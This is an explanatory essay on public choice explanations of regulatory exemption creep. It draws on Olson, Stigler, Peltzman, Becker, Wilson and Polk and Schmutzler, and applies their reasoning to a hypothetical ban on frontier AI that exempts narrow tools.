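# Why regulatory exemptions widen: public choice explanations and their application to frontier AI

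## What is exemption creep, and what does public choice say about it?

Laws and treaties that restrict an activity usually exempt some of it. A ban on a drug may exempt its medical use, and a tax on employers may exempt the smallest ones. Exemption creep is growth over time in the share of an activity that escapes a rule while the rule stays in force. Public choice is the study of politics on the assumption that voters, officials and firms pursue their own interests there, as people do in markets. Its theorists explain exemption creep by looking at who gains from a wider exemption and who loses from it.

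### Explicit and implicit exemptions

Drafters can write an exemption explicitly, by naming the people or transactions that a rule excuses in full or in part, or implicitly, through the wording of the rule's scope. The law professor Bradford (2004) gives the example of a rule that applies to "all green objects", which implicitly exempts objects of every other colour. Implicit exemptions in real rules are easy to miss. *Unrules* (Coglianese, Scheffler and Walters, 2021), a study of how US law lifts obligations, describes a federal regulation that forbids hospital staff to flush away unused medicines that count as hazardous waste. Most medicines do not, so hospital workers still pour most of them down the drain.

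Coglianese and colleagues do not count something as exempt if it falls outside a rule for reasons unrelated to the rule's purpose. Otherwise everything a rule doesn't cover would be exempt, and a brake-safety standard for cars would exempt banks. Exemption creep needs the same restriction. It occurs only when the conduct that escapes a rule still has the feature that prompted the rule. If a law against polluting engines exempts clean ones and drivers switch to clean engines, the share of engines outside the law rises steeply, but this is not creep because the law has worked.

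An exemption is not suspect in itself. Part of the cost of complying with a regulation, such as the time it takes to find out what the regulation requires, does not depend on the size of the firm. Bradford, in *Does Size Matter*, an article on small businesses, writes the total cost as

Total cost = FC + f(size),

where FC is the fixed part and f(size) the part that varies with size. If the fixed part is $10,000, a firm with ten workers pays $1,000 for each of them, and a firm with a thousand workers pays $10. The benefits of regulating a firm tend to vary in proportion to its size, so below some size the cost is likely to exceed the benefit. That alone does not justify an exemption, because exemptions have costs of their own: someone has to specify the line and police it, and firms will manoeuvre to get on the right side of it. On Bradford's account an exemption is efficient only if

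C > B + T,

where C is the cost of regulating the exempt firms, B the benefit of regulating them and T the cost of running the exemption.

A law with many exemptions may still be well made. Exemptions are common in US federal law. Coglianese and colleagues searched its statutes and regulations by computer and found roughly one word that lifts an obligation for every five or six that impose one. A broad exemption is also not a sign of creep if it was just as broad when the law passed.

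### Four routes

Exemptions widen most plainly when legislators or regulators amend a rule to exempt something it used to cover. In 2005 the US Congress amended the Safe Drinking Water Act of 1974 to exempt hydraulic fracturing, in which drillers pump fluid underground to crack rock and release gas. Critics call this the "Halliburton loophole", after an oil-services company. Coglianese and colleagues attribute it to lobbying by gas producers, not to any finding that the fluids were safe in drinking water. In 2018 Congress amended the Dodd–Frank Act, the main US banking law passed in response to the 2008 financial crisis, and excused smaller community banks from some of its capital requirements. Many of the act's obligations had at first applied to all banks.

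When an exemption depends on a numerical threshold, officials can widen it by changing the threshold. Bradford lists American exemptions based on employees, assets, shareholders and yearly sales, and notes that politicians and small-business groups frequently call for more of them. In Britain, *Medium sized business regulatory exemption assessment* (2023), which is official guidance, extends a presumption of exemption from business regulations to firms with 50 to 499 employees. The presumption had previously covered firms with up to 49. Departments still have some room to regulate the newly covered firms, so the real change may be smaller than it appears.

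Raising an exemption threshold does not always widen the exemption, because the economy may have grown too. Legal Planet's *Bracket Creep at OIRA* (2022) discusses the $100 million threshold that helps determine which federal regulations are important enough for White House review. An order President Reagan issued in 1981 used the same figure, but by 2022 the US economy had grown sevenfold in current dollars, so the equivalent share of the economy was about $700 million. The unchanged threshold now covers far smaller regulations than Reagan's officials had in mind, and raising it to $700 million would only restore its old scope. Whether a threshold change counts as creep therefore depends on how the share of activity below the threshold changes.

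An exemption can also widen without any change to its text or numbers, because the people who apply it come to read it more generously. In the United States, makers of medical devices must in principle put a new device through a full review of its safety and effectiveness by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A shorter path, known as 510(k), exists for devices that are "substantially equivalent" to one the agency has already cleared, and deciding which devices qualify takes judgment. By 2011, according to an Institute of Medicine report that Coglianese and colleagues cite, only 1 percent of devices reached the market through the full process. David Kessler, a former head of the FDA, has described the shorter path as "a little loophole" that became the rule. Generous reading by the agency and shrewd design by manufacturers probably both contributed, but the 1 percent figure does not separate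 their effects.

Exemptions can also widen through shrewd design, when firms change what they do until it qualifies and officials do nothing new. *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions* (2019), a theoretical article on exemptions for small firms, treats this as a basic drawback of exemptions, because they channel additional harmful activity towards the exempt firms. A large company might, for instance, hand its dirtiest work to a small contractor. In the United States, certifying a new type of aircraft can take five to nine years, while certifying an amended version of an existing type typically takes three to five, so a manufacturer that stays in the lighter category can start selling years earlier. Boeing used the shorter process for the 737 MAX, though it may have had other reasons for building on an older design.

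### Repeal, delay and non-enforcement

Other changes lighten a rule without widening an exemption. Repeal removes the obligation for everybody, as happened to much of the economic regulation of American airlines and trucking from the 1970s, whereas creep leaves it in place for some. Delay postpones the obligation. In 2018, for example, the US Environmental Protection Agency extended compliance deadlines in its coal ash disposal rule, but companies still had to comply by the new dates. Under non-enforcement, officials decline to pursue a breach, but it remains a breach and later officials may pursue it.

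Coglianese and colleagues group extended deadlines and non-enforcement with exemptions as "unrules", which is reasonable because they aim to measure how much of the law lifts obligations. Exemption creep is a narrower idea. A firm inside an exemption knows that the law does not bind it and can build a business on that knowledge, which gives it a reason to want the exemption wider. A firm that relies on an official's forbearance has a much less secure basis for a business. The border is not sharp, since a deadline that officials extend every year for a decade is effectively an exemption.

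Officials grant waivers case by case, and a single waiver does not change the rule. Waivers amount to creep once officials grant them so readily that a whole class of firms can count on getting one. In *Delegating powers to grant exemptions*, the New Zealand Legislation Advisory Committee advises drafters to put stronger safeguards on a power to vary a law's scope, or to excuse a whole class, than on a power to make a minor concession to one person.

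### What public choice assumes

On an older view, regulators serve the public and widen an exemption when they learn that the rule does more harm than good in borderline cases. Earnhart, Jacobson and colleagues model this in *Discretionary Exemptions from Environmental Regulation*. In their model, exemptions from an inflexible pollution limit raise social welfare, and perhaps even reduce pollution, because they shift emissions cuts to the firms that can make them most cheaply. The result depends on a regulator who is fully informed, benevolent and free of constraints. Public choice theorists do not assume such a regulator. Buchanan, who won the 1986 Nobel prize in economics and helped to found the field, lists its core presuppositions in his retrospect *Public Choice* (2003): explanations of politics start from individuals, these individuals choose rationally, and politics is a form of exchange.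 He describes the field as "politics without romance". He complains that economists of the mid-twentieth century compared real markets with an ideal government. He and his colleagues applied to voters, legislators and bureaucrats the kind of analysis that others had kept for buyers and sellers.

Public choice breaks down sentences that have "the government" as their subject. An introduction to the field on Econlib, an online economics library, breaks "The government decided to raise taxes" into questions about which officials introduced the bill, which committee chairs let it advance, and which taxpayers will now lobby for exemptions. These people need not differ in character, but they do differ in position. Legislators, agency heads and professional lobbyists know one another and deal with one another repeatedly, so they can easily bargain over the details of a law. An ordinary voter has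 little reason to learn that those details exist, because a single vote almost never decides anything. Wider exemptions can then pass because a few people gain a great deal from them while many people each lose a little. This explanation relies on a theory of how large and small groups organise. Buchanan lists the increasing number of "exemptions, and loopholes" in the tax system among the things that public choice lets people understand, but he does not test the claim.

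Public choice theory assumes a milder form of self-interest than many people think. Buchanan concedes that people act from many motives, that the economic model isolates one of them, and that it predicts somewhat less well in politics than in markets. He accepts that officials may act to some degree for what they take to be the general interest, but argues that ordinary incentives still affect them. Public choice theorists can therefore explain exemption creep without assuming that officials are corrupt. It also follows that a wider exemption is weak evidence for their theory on its own, because a regulator may make the same amendment after learning something or after giving way to pressure.

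### A running example

Suppose a country bans building or operating any AI system that scores above a certain level on a set of official tests. The law exempts narrow tools, defined as systems built for a limited task or kept under human direction. (Actual proposals to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would usually allow such tools too.) The ban mainly affects developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. It contains both kinds of exemption, since it exempts narrow tools explicitly and every system below the level implicitly.

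Amending the exemption would be the visible way to widen it. Two years on, hospitals and the defence ministry want stronger systems of their own, and the legislature adds medical research and national security to the list of permitted uses. Or the regulator raises the threshold, arguing that systems just under the old level have done no harm. The exemption might also widen without any amendment. If the drafters had measured capability indirectly, through a compute threshold (a legal line set by the number of calculations used to train a model), developers who learned to get more out of each calculation could build increasingly strong systems while staying below it. That would be the reverse of what happened with the $100 million line in Washington, where the rule's reach widened because the line stayed the same.

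The meaning of "under human direction" can also loosen without a vote or any change to the statute. At first the regulator might require a person to approve each action before the system performs it. Later it might accept a person who reads through a log in the evening, and later still a person who could switch the system off if anything looked wrong.

Developers can redesign their products to qualify for an exemption. One might split a general model into twenty products, such as a contract drafter and a code writer, each with its own limited task but all running on the same underlying model. Another might add an approval button that users press without reading what they approve. A company that gave up on general systems and built a program that could only predict protein shapes, however, would have complied. A regulator looking at the twenty products one at a time might find it hard to tell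 their developer from the protein company.

Suppose the share of systems above the banned level that were exempt as tools rose from 10 percent in the first year to 40 percent in the fifth, while the ban stayed fully in force. How much of this the public would see depends a good deal on how it happened. Amending the law takes a vote, reinterpreting it may take one letter from an agency, and redesigning systems to qualify as tools takes no official decision.

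Two questions remain. The first is whether exemptions widen because the people who benefit press for it, because officials find good reasons to widen them, or because technology changes while the law does not. The second is whether exemptions are more likely to widen in frontier AI than in earlier industries, given that its developers are few and rich and that the boundaries of a tool are hard to define.

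## Why would a few beneficiaries prevail over a large public?

Olson (1965) argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* that large groups usually fail to organise even when every member would gain. Many economists and political scientists had assumed that people who share an interest will act together to further it. If that were true, an exemption that enriched four companies at the expense of a hundred million people would rarely get through a legislature, because the hundred million would organise and stop it. Economists at the University of Chicago later used reasoning similar to Olson's to explain regulation, and the public choice account of exemption creep rests largely on their work.

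### When lobbying pays

A law that helps a group helps all of its members, including those who did nothing to get it. An exemption for an industry covers the firm that hired the lobbyists and also the firm that kept its money. Economists call it free riding when someone leaves others to pay for a thing from which he benefits anyway. A self-interested member, Olson reasoned, compares the cost of lobbying with its own share of the gain and ignores everyone else's. Suppose a group would gain G from a law, member i would receive the fraction s of that gain, and spending c on lobbying would raise the chance of the law by Δp. The member pays alone only if

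s × Δp × G > c.

Lobbying is worthwhile for the group as a whole whenever Δp × G > c. In a large group, each member's share s is tiny, so much of the lobbying that would profit the group isn't worthwhile for an individual member to fund.

Suppose, with invented figures, that in the country that bans powerful AI systems but exempts narrow tools, a wider tool exemption would be worth $400 million a year to four equal firms and would cost each of 100 million people $10 a year. Suppose also that spending $1 million on lobbying raises the chance of getting it by 2 percentage points. Each firm would gain $100 million, so its expected return from the lobbying is $2 million, and any one of the four would spend the $1 million even if the other three refused to contribute. If the same $400 million were divided equally among 400 firms, each would gain $1 million and expect only $20,000 from the lobbying,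 so each would do nothing, although the 400 together would expect $8 million. Counting ten years of gains instead of one raises each firm's expected return to only $200,000, still far short of the cost.

The public is in a much worse position to lobby than the 400 firms, although it loses $1 billion a year, more than twice what they gain. If $1 million of counter-lobbying cut the chance of the exemption by 2 percentage points, it would save the public $20 million on average, but each person's share would be only 20 cents.

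Four firms acting separately would still spend less than would be best for them jointly. If a second million dollars added only half a point, one firm would expect $500,000 from it and would not spend it, although the four together would expect $2 million. Olson's dictionary entry *collective action* (2008) uses the example of a tax loophole shared by two large firms. He expects small groups to close this gap by bargaining, because each firm notices when another stops paying. In a group of a million, nobody notices when one member stops paying, and there is nothing to bargain over.

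Firms are seldom equal in size, and whether an industry lobbies depends more on the largest firm's share of the gain than on the number of firms. If one of the 400 firms would take half of the gain, it expects $4 million from the first $1 million of lobbying, so it pays for the lobbying and the other 399 ride free. Olson called this "exploitation of the great by the small". An industry with hundreds of firms can therefore lobby like a small one if one of its firms is very large.

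### Large groups that do organise

Trade unions, farmers' associations and medical associations are large but lobby a great deal. Olson attributed this to selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a member contributes. Some unions have made membership a condition of employment. Farm organisations in the United States get most of their members by deducting dues from farmers' rebates from associated cooperatives and insurance companies, and professional associations offer journals, referrals and insurance. In the example, a trade association that could make all 400 firms pay $2,500 each would raise the $1 million and give each firm an expected return of $20,000. Consumers, taxpayers and the unemployed have no such incentives, and Olson knew of no major country where most consumers belonged to an organisation working mainly for them.

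This is a good reply, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because one can usually find some perk that a successful organisation gives its members. It also leaves out a point that the legal scholar Posner made in *Theories of Economic Regulation* (1974). Ten firms that give $1,000 each raise $10,000, and an industry of 10,000 members can raise the same amount with $1 each. People may well give a dollar without calculating whether it will make a difference. By the same arithmetic, the 100 million losers in the example could raise $1 million with a cent each.

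Esteban and Ray's *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox* gives conditions under which larger groups are more effective. In its model, much depends on how steeply the burden of lobbying rises as one member does more of it. If the burden rises with the square of the effort, or faster, larger groups are more effective even when members have to split a fixed prize. Roughly, if a group has a hundred times as many members, each has a hundredth of the stake but still makes a hundredth of the effort, because small efforts are easy, so the total effort is no smaller. A citizen can write one letter to a legislator in a spare evening, but he might lose his job by the time he writes a fiftieth. Companies buy lobbying at market prices, so their burden probably rises more slowly.

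On that reasoning, a public with $1 billion at stake should prevail over firms with $400 million. But a person has to learn that the exemption exists before he can write a letter, and learning about it takes the same time whether he then writes one letter or fifty. Few people will spend an hour reading about the definition of a tool to protect an expected 20 cents. The explanation for why a few beneficiaries prevail therefore depends at least as much on what voters know as on free riding.

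### Why voters do not notice

George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) explains the success of small groups mainly by voters' ignorance. Stigler argued that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. (The article is usually cited for regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, but Stigler never used the phrase in it, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.) Someone choosing between a train and a plane has a reason to learn about both, because they suffer from a bad choice. The same person votes once every few years for a representative who will decide hundreds of questions, most of which hardly affect them. If a policy takes a little from each of many people, none of them has enough reason to find out and act on it.

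Stigler wrote that if a representative denies ten large industries their favours, all ten will work to elect somebody more obliging. The people who lose from oil import quotas, farm subsidies and unneeded navy shipyards do not form a bloc that could protect the representative, because each of them cares only slightly about each item. In Stigler's example, the oil import quotas cost Americans at least $5 billion a year in higher prices, and the industry would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash. He thought voters would have rejected the quotas in an informed referendum.

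Stigler's main cases were favours that restricted other people, such as import quotas and occupational licences. An exemption instead frees the beneficiary from a restriction. Kahn (1990), in *The Politics of Unregulation*, argued that the same reasoning applies, because a small group can profit from the absence of a rule as well as from its presence, and the public is equally badly organised in both cases. He cited the cotton and textile interests that helped to weaken American standards for flammable fabrics. He complained that public choice writers had hardly looked at such cases and had gone on to recommend obstacles to new regulation, which would help those who gained from its absence.

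One of Stigler's tests concerned something close to an exemption threshold, the weight limits that every American state had set for trucks by the early 1930s. Farmers with trucks wanted high limits, railways wanted low ones where trucks competed with them, mostly on short hauls, and the public had an interest in protecting bad roads from damage. Stigler found higher limits in states where farms had more trucks, where the average rail haul was longer and where more of the roads had good surfaces. These factors accounted for about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The railways' influence was plain in Texas and Louisiana, where a truck that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the trains, could carry 7,000 pounds, compared with 14,000 for one that served a single station.

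The results fit the theory, but a legislature that wanted to help farmers and preserve roads would have produced part of the same pattern. They also cover only one point in time, so they do not show the limits changing as one side gained strength. Stigler's second test, on when states began to license occupations, gave the theory less support. More than half of the estimated effects were not statistically significant, and he called the results "not robust". Larger occupations also generally got their licences earlier, which fits poorly with the view that small groups win. He offered only "plausible conjectures" about how industries overcome free riding, such as that a concentrated industry can put more money into a campaign for legislation, though later writers have often been more confident about this.

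### Why officials stop short

Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, turned Stigler's argument into equations and found a limit that Stigler had mentioned only in passing. Peltzman's official wants the largest possible majority, M:

M = n × f − (N − n) × h

Here N is the number of voters, n the number who gain from a policy, f the net probability that a gainer supports the official and h the net probability that a loser opposes him. The probability f rises with the amount each gainer receives, but each extra dollar raises it by less. The probability h rises with the amount each loser pays, and each extra dollar raises it by more. The official therefore increases the transfer until the last dollar adds as much opposition as support. As long as opposition rises with the losers' losses, he stops before the gainers receive as much as a broker working only for them would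 have obtained.

An official can set an exemption's width in the same way. Suppose he could widen the tool exemption in ten equal steps. The first step gains him 10 units of support from the developers, the second 9, and so on down to 1. The first step also creates 1 unit of opposition, the second 2, and so on up to 10. He takes five steps, because the fifth adds 6 units of support and 5 of opposition, while a sixth would add 5 of support and 6 of opposition. The result falls between the ten steps the developers wanted and the zero their opponents wanted. If an accident then doubles public opposition to each step, his best width falls to three steps.

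So creep should stop somewhere. The example also shows that the theory explains an exemption's width more readily than its growth. An exemption that has settled at five steps widens further only if something shifts the balance, for example because the industry becomes richer or the public loses interest. Posner described a shift in which a legislature sets up an agency when it cares about the problem, then watches the agency less as other business piles up. Peltzman described a shift that follows the economy. He expected officials to spread losses as well as gains, so that regulation leans towards producers in depressions and towards consumers in booms. If he was right, exemptions should widen more in bad years.

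Officials also divide the gains among more people than an industry would choose on its own. Under the oil import quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4 percent of their daily input and the largest 3.8 percent. Peltzman treated this as a general pattern in which officials win support by including some of the likely losers among the beneficiaries. An official who wanted to relax the AI ban for large developers might also exempt hospitals and universities, giving some of the people best able to object a reason to keep quiet. Peltzman's model limits each beneficiary's gain, but the number of beneficiaries can rise, and with it the share of activity that is exempt.

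His limit depends on the losers noticing. He says that pure protection of producers makes sense for an official only if consumers offer no resistance at the margin. That condition is far-fetched for a tariff on bread, but it may be close to the truth for a change to the fourth paragraph of a definition, in which case the official in the example has no reason to stop at five steps.

### Waste as a brake

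Becker (1983), in *A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence*, argued that waste limits the influence of the groups that a policy favours. The waste is the policy's deadweight cost, the part of the public's loss that nobody gains. In the example, the public loses $1 billion a year and the firms gain $400 million, so the deadweight cost is $600 million. Becker argued that higher deadweight costs discourage pressure from the groups that a policy favours and encourage it from the groups that pay. Suppose that a further widening would let in systems that are dangerous and not very profitable, costing the public another $1 billion and bringing the firms only $50 million. The public would then lose $20 for every dollar the firms gained, up from $2.50. The first million dollars of lobbying would be worth only $250,000 to each firm, so none would pay for it alone.

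On this view, most exemptions that spread do little harm relative to what they save, and wasteful ones meet resistance early. Exemption creep would then be much less worrying. Becker thought his analysis reconciled the idea that governments correct market failures with the idea that they favour the powerful.

But the two halves of his argument are not equally reliable. Firms will drop a widening that brings them little profit even if nobody opposes it. They have no reason to drop one that brings them $400 million and does $5 billion of harm unless the people harmed push back, and those people may not. Doubling the loss in the example from $10 a head to $20 raises each person's expected return on the counter-lobbying from 20 cents to 40, which is still too little to draw many people into politics. In Stigler's example of oil quotas, consumers paid about twice what the industry gained, on his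 figures, yet the scheme had lasted for more than a decade when he wrote. Resistance is probably weaker still when the harm is a risk of a future accident, because until the accident happens nobody has lost anything they can see.

### Who speaks for the losers, and why strict rules pass

So Becker's brake works only if someone acts for people who would not act for themselves. The political scientist James Q. Wilson allowed for such advocates in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), which he edited, by sorting policies according to whether their benefits and costs are each concentrated or diffuse.

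| Who gains | Who pays | Wilson's name for it |
|---|---|---|
| A few, a lot each | Many, a little each | Client politics |
| Many, a little each | A few, a lot each | Entrepreneurial politics |
| A few | Another few | Interest-group politics |
| Many | Many | Majoritarian politics |

Widening an exemption is normally client politics, whereas passing a strict rule is often entrepreneurial politics. On Olson's reasoning, strict rules should hardly ever pass, because the few they would burden are organised and the many they would benefit are not. Wilson explained their passage by the work of political entrepreneurs, who are activists, journalists or politicians who make a diffuse public care, often with the help of a scandal. The usual example is Ralph Nader, whose 1965 book attacked the safety of American cars. Free riding does not hold entrepreneurs back, because they personally receive the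 rewards, which are votes, fame or a sense of having done right. Stigler had similarly remarked that in very large industries such as farming, the political party itself does the organising.

The group-size theory has difficulty explaining the car industry. Posner once thought that an industry with few firms and many employees was the one clear case in which the theory predicted success, because the firms could organise easily and the employees had votes. American car makers fitted that description but still failed to block rules on safety and emissions. Posner also questioned an older version of the capture theory, asking why an industry strong enough to take over an agency could not have prevented its creation. He preferred the economic theory to its rivals, but judged it still "so spongy" that almost any observation could be reconciled with it.

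Kahn saw a similar puzzle in the success of deregulation. American airlines and truckers had profited for decades from rules that kept competitors out, yet lawmakers removed much of that protection over their objections. Kahn argued that either the public interest sometimes wins for reasons the model leaves out, or circumstances had changed so that deregulation now suited some private interest. Defenders of the theory took the second view. One of them, Ronald Cass, suggested that new technology had made the protected industries easier to enter and that outsiders could get information more easily. Another explanation, based on Becker's argument, is that the protection had become too wasteful to defend. Both explanations are possible, but they are easier to produce after deregulation has happened than before.

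Kahn also objected, more basically, that much of the empirical work in public choice mistook correlation for cause. Almost any law benefits somebody, and whoever benefits will usually support it, but their support does not show that they brought the law about. The same is true of exemptions.

Organised interests have also lost before agencies when no change in circumstances helped their opponents. *Public Interested Regulation* (Croley, 2000) examines three such cases: the US Environmental Protection Agency's rules on ozone and fine particles, the Food and Drug Administration's rules on tobacco, and a decision about national banks by the office that supervises them. Croley found that standard interest-group accounts could not explain these outcomes, and attributed them largely to administrators' convictions and the procedures that agencies have to follow. He chose the cases because they look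 like exceptions, so they cannot show how common exceptions are, but they do rule out the claim that diffuse interests always lose.

None of this helps the theory explain why strict laws pass, but that failure does much less damage to its account of exemption creep, because passing a law and widening an exemption are usually different kinds of contest. A ban that follows a disaster has the public's attention, and a politician can build a reputation on it. An amendment to the definition of a tool four years later won't build anyone's reputation, and the entrepreneur who pushed for the ban has probably moved on. Wilson's scheme allows for this, since one statute can begin as entrepreneurial politics and continue as client politics. But this explanation attributes to salience, meaning how much attention the public pays to an issue, much of what Olson attributed to group size.

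Advocacy organisations can offset some of the beneficiaries' advantage because they keep following a rule after politicians have moved on. A consumer or environmental group with paid staff has already done the work of learning about the rule, and its donors often give out of conviction rather than for a return. But its few staff have many rules to watch, so they will miss some amendments that an affected firm would notice.

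An organised party that loses money is a more dependable obstacle. Stigler's licensing study, despite its weaknesses, gives an example. Most of the occupations he studied served the general public, but veterinarians had one well-defined set of customers, livestock farmers, and states with more livestock relative to their rural population licensed veterinarians later. He also found that licensed occupations worked for businesses less often than unlicensed ones did, as we would expect if businesses oppose licences that raise their wage bills. In the AI example, insurers who paid for the accidents would be in the livestock farmers' position. A developer that had already spent heavily on complying with the ban might also fight a wider exemption, or it might decide to use it.

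## Why do firms seek a loophole instead of fighting the whole rule?

A firm burdened by a rule can lobby to weaken it for everyone it covers (general lobbying) or to win relief for only itself or its industry (loophole lobbying). General lobbying also benefits firms that don't contribute to it, whereas a loophole benefits only the firms it exempts and may hurt their competitors. A firm with limited money will therefore tend to seek a loophole when it has a fair chance of getting one, which leaves less money for fighting the rule itself. So a legislature that is willing to grant exemptions may meet less resistance to the rule as a whole.

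### Two lobbies and one tax

Polk and Schmutzler, in *Lobbying against environmental regulation vs. lobbying for loopholes*, an article published in 2005, turn this into a model. Two industries face a pollution tax, and each has a lobby that can spend on general lobbying, g, and on loophole lobbying, p. The tax on industry i is

tᵢ = T( t(g₁ + g₂), lᵢ(pᵢ, pⱼ) ).

Here t is the base tax. It depends only on the two industries' combined general lobbying, so a dollar from either one lowers it for both. Industry i's loophole, lᵢ, grows with the industry's own loophole lobbying and usually shrinks when the other industry does more, since the two compete for the same favours. Both kinds of lobbying have diminishing returns.

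A parameter θ measures how effective loophole lobbying is. When θ is higher, the same spending produces a larger loophole and each extra dollar adds more to it. Polk and Schmutzler mainly have in mind how much flexibility the regulator has. The German energy tax had a high θ, with gentler treatment for manufacturing than for services and a complicated set of special rules for particular sectors. A motorway speed limit has a low one, because nobody could imagine an exemption for Audi or Porsche alone. German car makers have had to fight speed limits as such, and have done so very successfully. (Polk and Schmutzler concede that this does not explain why other countries have stricter limits.)

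In the basic version, each of the two lobbies has a fixed budget of one unit, so spending more on loopholes leaves less for general lobbying. Both lobbies choose their split at the same time, and only once. An equilibrium is a pair of choices that neither lobby would want to change on its own, and it is symmetric if both choices are the same.

Loophole lobbying must increase when loopholes become easier to get (a higher θ), if the lobbies have identical payoffs and the equilibrium is symmetric both before and after the change (Proposition 1). With fixed budgets and symmetric equilibria, a higher θ reduces pollution if its direct effect on the size of loopholes is small enough (Proposition 2). The direct effect is how much loopholes would grow if nobody changed their spending, and it lowers the tax each industry pays. Two other effects raise that tax. Each lobby moves money out of the common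 fight against the base tax, which raises the base tax for both, and each lobby's extra loophole lobbying shrinks the other's loophole. If these two effects together outweigh the direct effect, making loopholes easier to get raises the tax on both industries.

### A worked example

A linear simplification, with invented numbers, makes the result easier to see. Each lobby has one unit to spend, and the tax on industry i is

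tᵢ = 10 − 2(g₁ + g₂) − θpᵢ + 0.5pⱼ.

Whatever the other lobby does, a lobby's own unit cuts its tax by 2 if spent on general lobbying and by θ if spent on seeking a loophole. At θ = 1.9, both lobby generally, and each pays 10 − 4 = 6. At θ = 2.1, the first industry's tax depends on the two lobbies' choices as follows.

| | Second lobbies generally | Second seeks a loophole |
|---|---|---|
| First lobbies generally | 6 | 8.5 |
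| First seeks a loophole | 5.9 | 8.4 |

Whatever the second lobby does, the first saves 0.1 by seeking a loophole. The same is true for the second lobby, so both seek loopholes and each pays 8.4. Each lobby's choice saves it 0.1 but costs the other 2.5, of which 2 comes from lost general lobbying and 0.5 from competition for favours.

The tax rises from 6 to 8.4 because the lobbies switch to loopholes. Once they have put everything into loopholes, only the direct effect remains, so the tax falls as θ rises further and drops below 6 when θ passes 4.5. In this example, easier loopholes lead to a stricter rule only if θ is between 2 and 4.5. In Polk and Schmutzler's model, lobbies would switch gradually because of diminishing returns.

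### When lobbies can spend more

A lobby with an unlimited budget can push harder for both loopholes and a lower base tax, and the result then depends on how the loophole works. Suppose it takes a fixed amount off the tax. A firm with lower costs sells more, so it gains more from each further cut in its costs, including a cut in the base tax. Making loopholes easier to get then tends to increase both kinds of lobbying, so taxes fall and Polk and Schmutzler's paradox disappears.

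If a loophole takes a percentage off the tax, an industry that escapes 90 percent of it keeps only 10 cents of every dollar that general lobbying cuts from the base tax, so it has much less reason to contribute to such lobbying. Polk and Schmutzler show that loophole lobbying then crowds out general lobbying if the industry's market is large relative to the tax it pays and some milder conditions hold. Even then, the tax rises only if the loss of general lobbying outweighs the larger loopholes.

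Exemptions from a ban are probably closer to the percentage kind. In the country that bans powerful AI systems but exempts narrow tools, a developer that made only exempt tools would gain nothing from a weaker ban on everything else. The model doesn't depend on the rule being a tax. In an earlier version, Polk and Schmutzler (2003), two firms lobby over how much pollution the law allows, and the results are similar.

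### Do firms lobby alone when they can?

American firms often lobby alone. Bombardini and Trebbi (2011), in *Competition and Political Organization*, used US lobbyists' mandatory reports to calculate how each industry's lobbying on trade policy from 1999 to 2001 was split between individual firms and trade associations. Individual firms did more than 90 percent of the lobbying in 40 to 55 percent of industries, depending on the sample, while associations did that much in only 15 to 20 percent. Individual firms did a larger share in industries dominated by a few firms, which doesn't fit easily with the view that small groups find it easiest to act together.

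Bombardini and Trebbi use competition to explain why some firms lobby together for tariffs and others lobby separately. A firm that wins a tariff on its own product can raise its price, but it will lose customers if other domestic products are close substitutes. It would then rather have a tariff on the whole sector. This reasoning may not carry over to exemptions. An exemption lowers a firm's costs, and a cost advantage that its competitors lack is worth more when products are close substitutes. Firms that lobby together for tariffs might well lobby separately for exemptions.

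Whether private lobbying replaces collective lobbying is less certain. In *Are collective political actions and private political actions substitutes or complements?*, Jia (2014) used six national surveys of privately owned Chinese firms between 1995 and 2006. Members of the main national business federation were more likely than other firms to seek seats for themselves in the legislature or its advisory body, especially where the state had more wealth to redistribute. This is evidence against a simple trade-off, and it fits the version of the model with unlimited budgets and fixed-amount loopholes better than the version with fixed budgets. But some firms may be more inclined towards both kinds of political action, and a seat in a legislature is not a loophole.

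The German energy tax offers a test closer to the model. Anger, Böhringer and Lange (2015), in *The political economy of energy tax differentiation across industries*, found that industries that could not easily cut their energy use paid lower rates, as they had predicted for a government sufficiently open to lobbying. An earlier version, Anger, Böhringer and Lange (2006), also linked the differences in rates to the presence of industry lobby groups, market concentration and exposure to foreign trade. These findings concern which industries got loopholes, and leave open whether the loopholes made the tax as a whole stricter.

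### Exemptions as coalition builders

If Polk and Schmutzler are right, an exemption can help a strict rule pass. Without an exemption for tools, hospitals, banks, software firms and frontier developers would all have the same reason to lobby against the AI ban, and nothing else to lobby for. With the exemption, each can lobby to have its own products count as tools, so fewer would contribute to the common campaign against the ban. A legislator who wants the ban might accept the exemption for that reason alone, even if he thinks it is bad policy.

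Firms seem to recognise the danger. Polk and Schmutzler suggest that firms may prefer a law that requires the same standard for all of them, even though such a law can make a given cut in pollution more expensive. Under a uniform standard, a firm can get relief only by helping to weaken the standard for everyone. Polk and Schmutzler also treat trade associations as a remedy for excessive loophole lobbying. In 2002 the German car makers' association called for a common front with the hauliers' association against a charge on heavy vehicles, and warned against speculation about how the burden would be shared.

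Votes work a little differently from lobbying money, because a legislator can be asked to support a bill in return for an exemption. The US tax reform of 1986 removed tax breaks instead of restricting an activity, but its sponsors also had to decide who would escape. Members of the Senate Finance Committee spent two weeks adding special-interest amendments to the bill. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Road to Revision*, the chairman, Bob Packwood, halted the sessions just before members approved changes that would have cost about $100 billion in revenue, then gathered a group of senators who supported the reform. *Showdown at Gucci Gulch*, Glastris's review of a book about the episode, describes how the group met in secret to find $35 billion of tax breaks to abolish and protected their own favourites as a reward for backing the bill. The reform passed, but twenty years later the Tax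 Foundation, a think tank, wrote that lawmakers had since undone much of it by granting new preferences.

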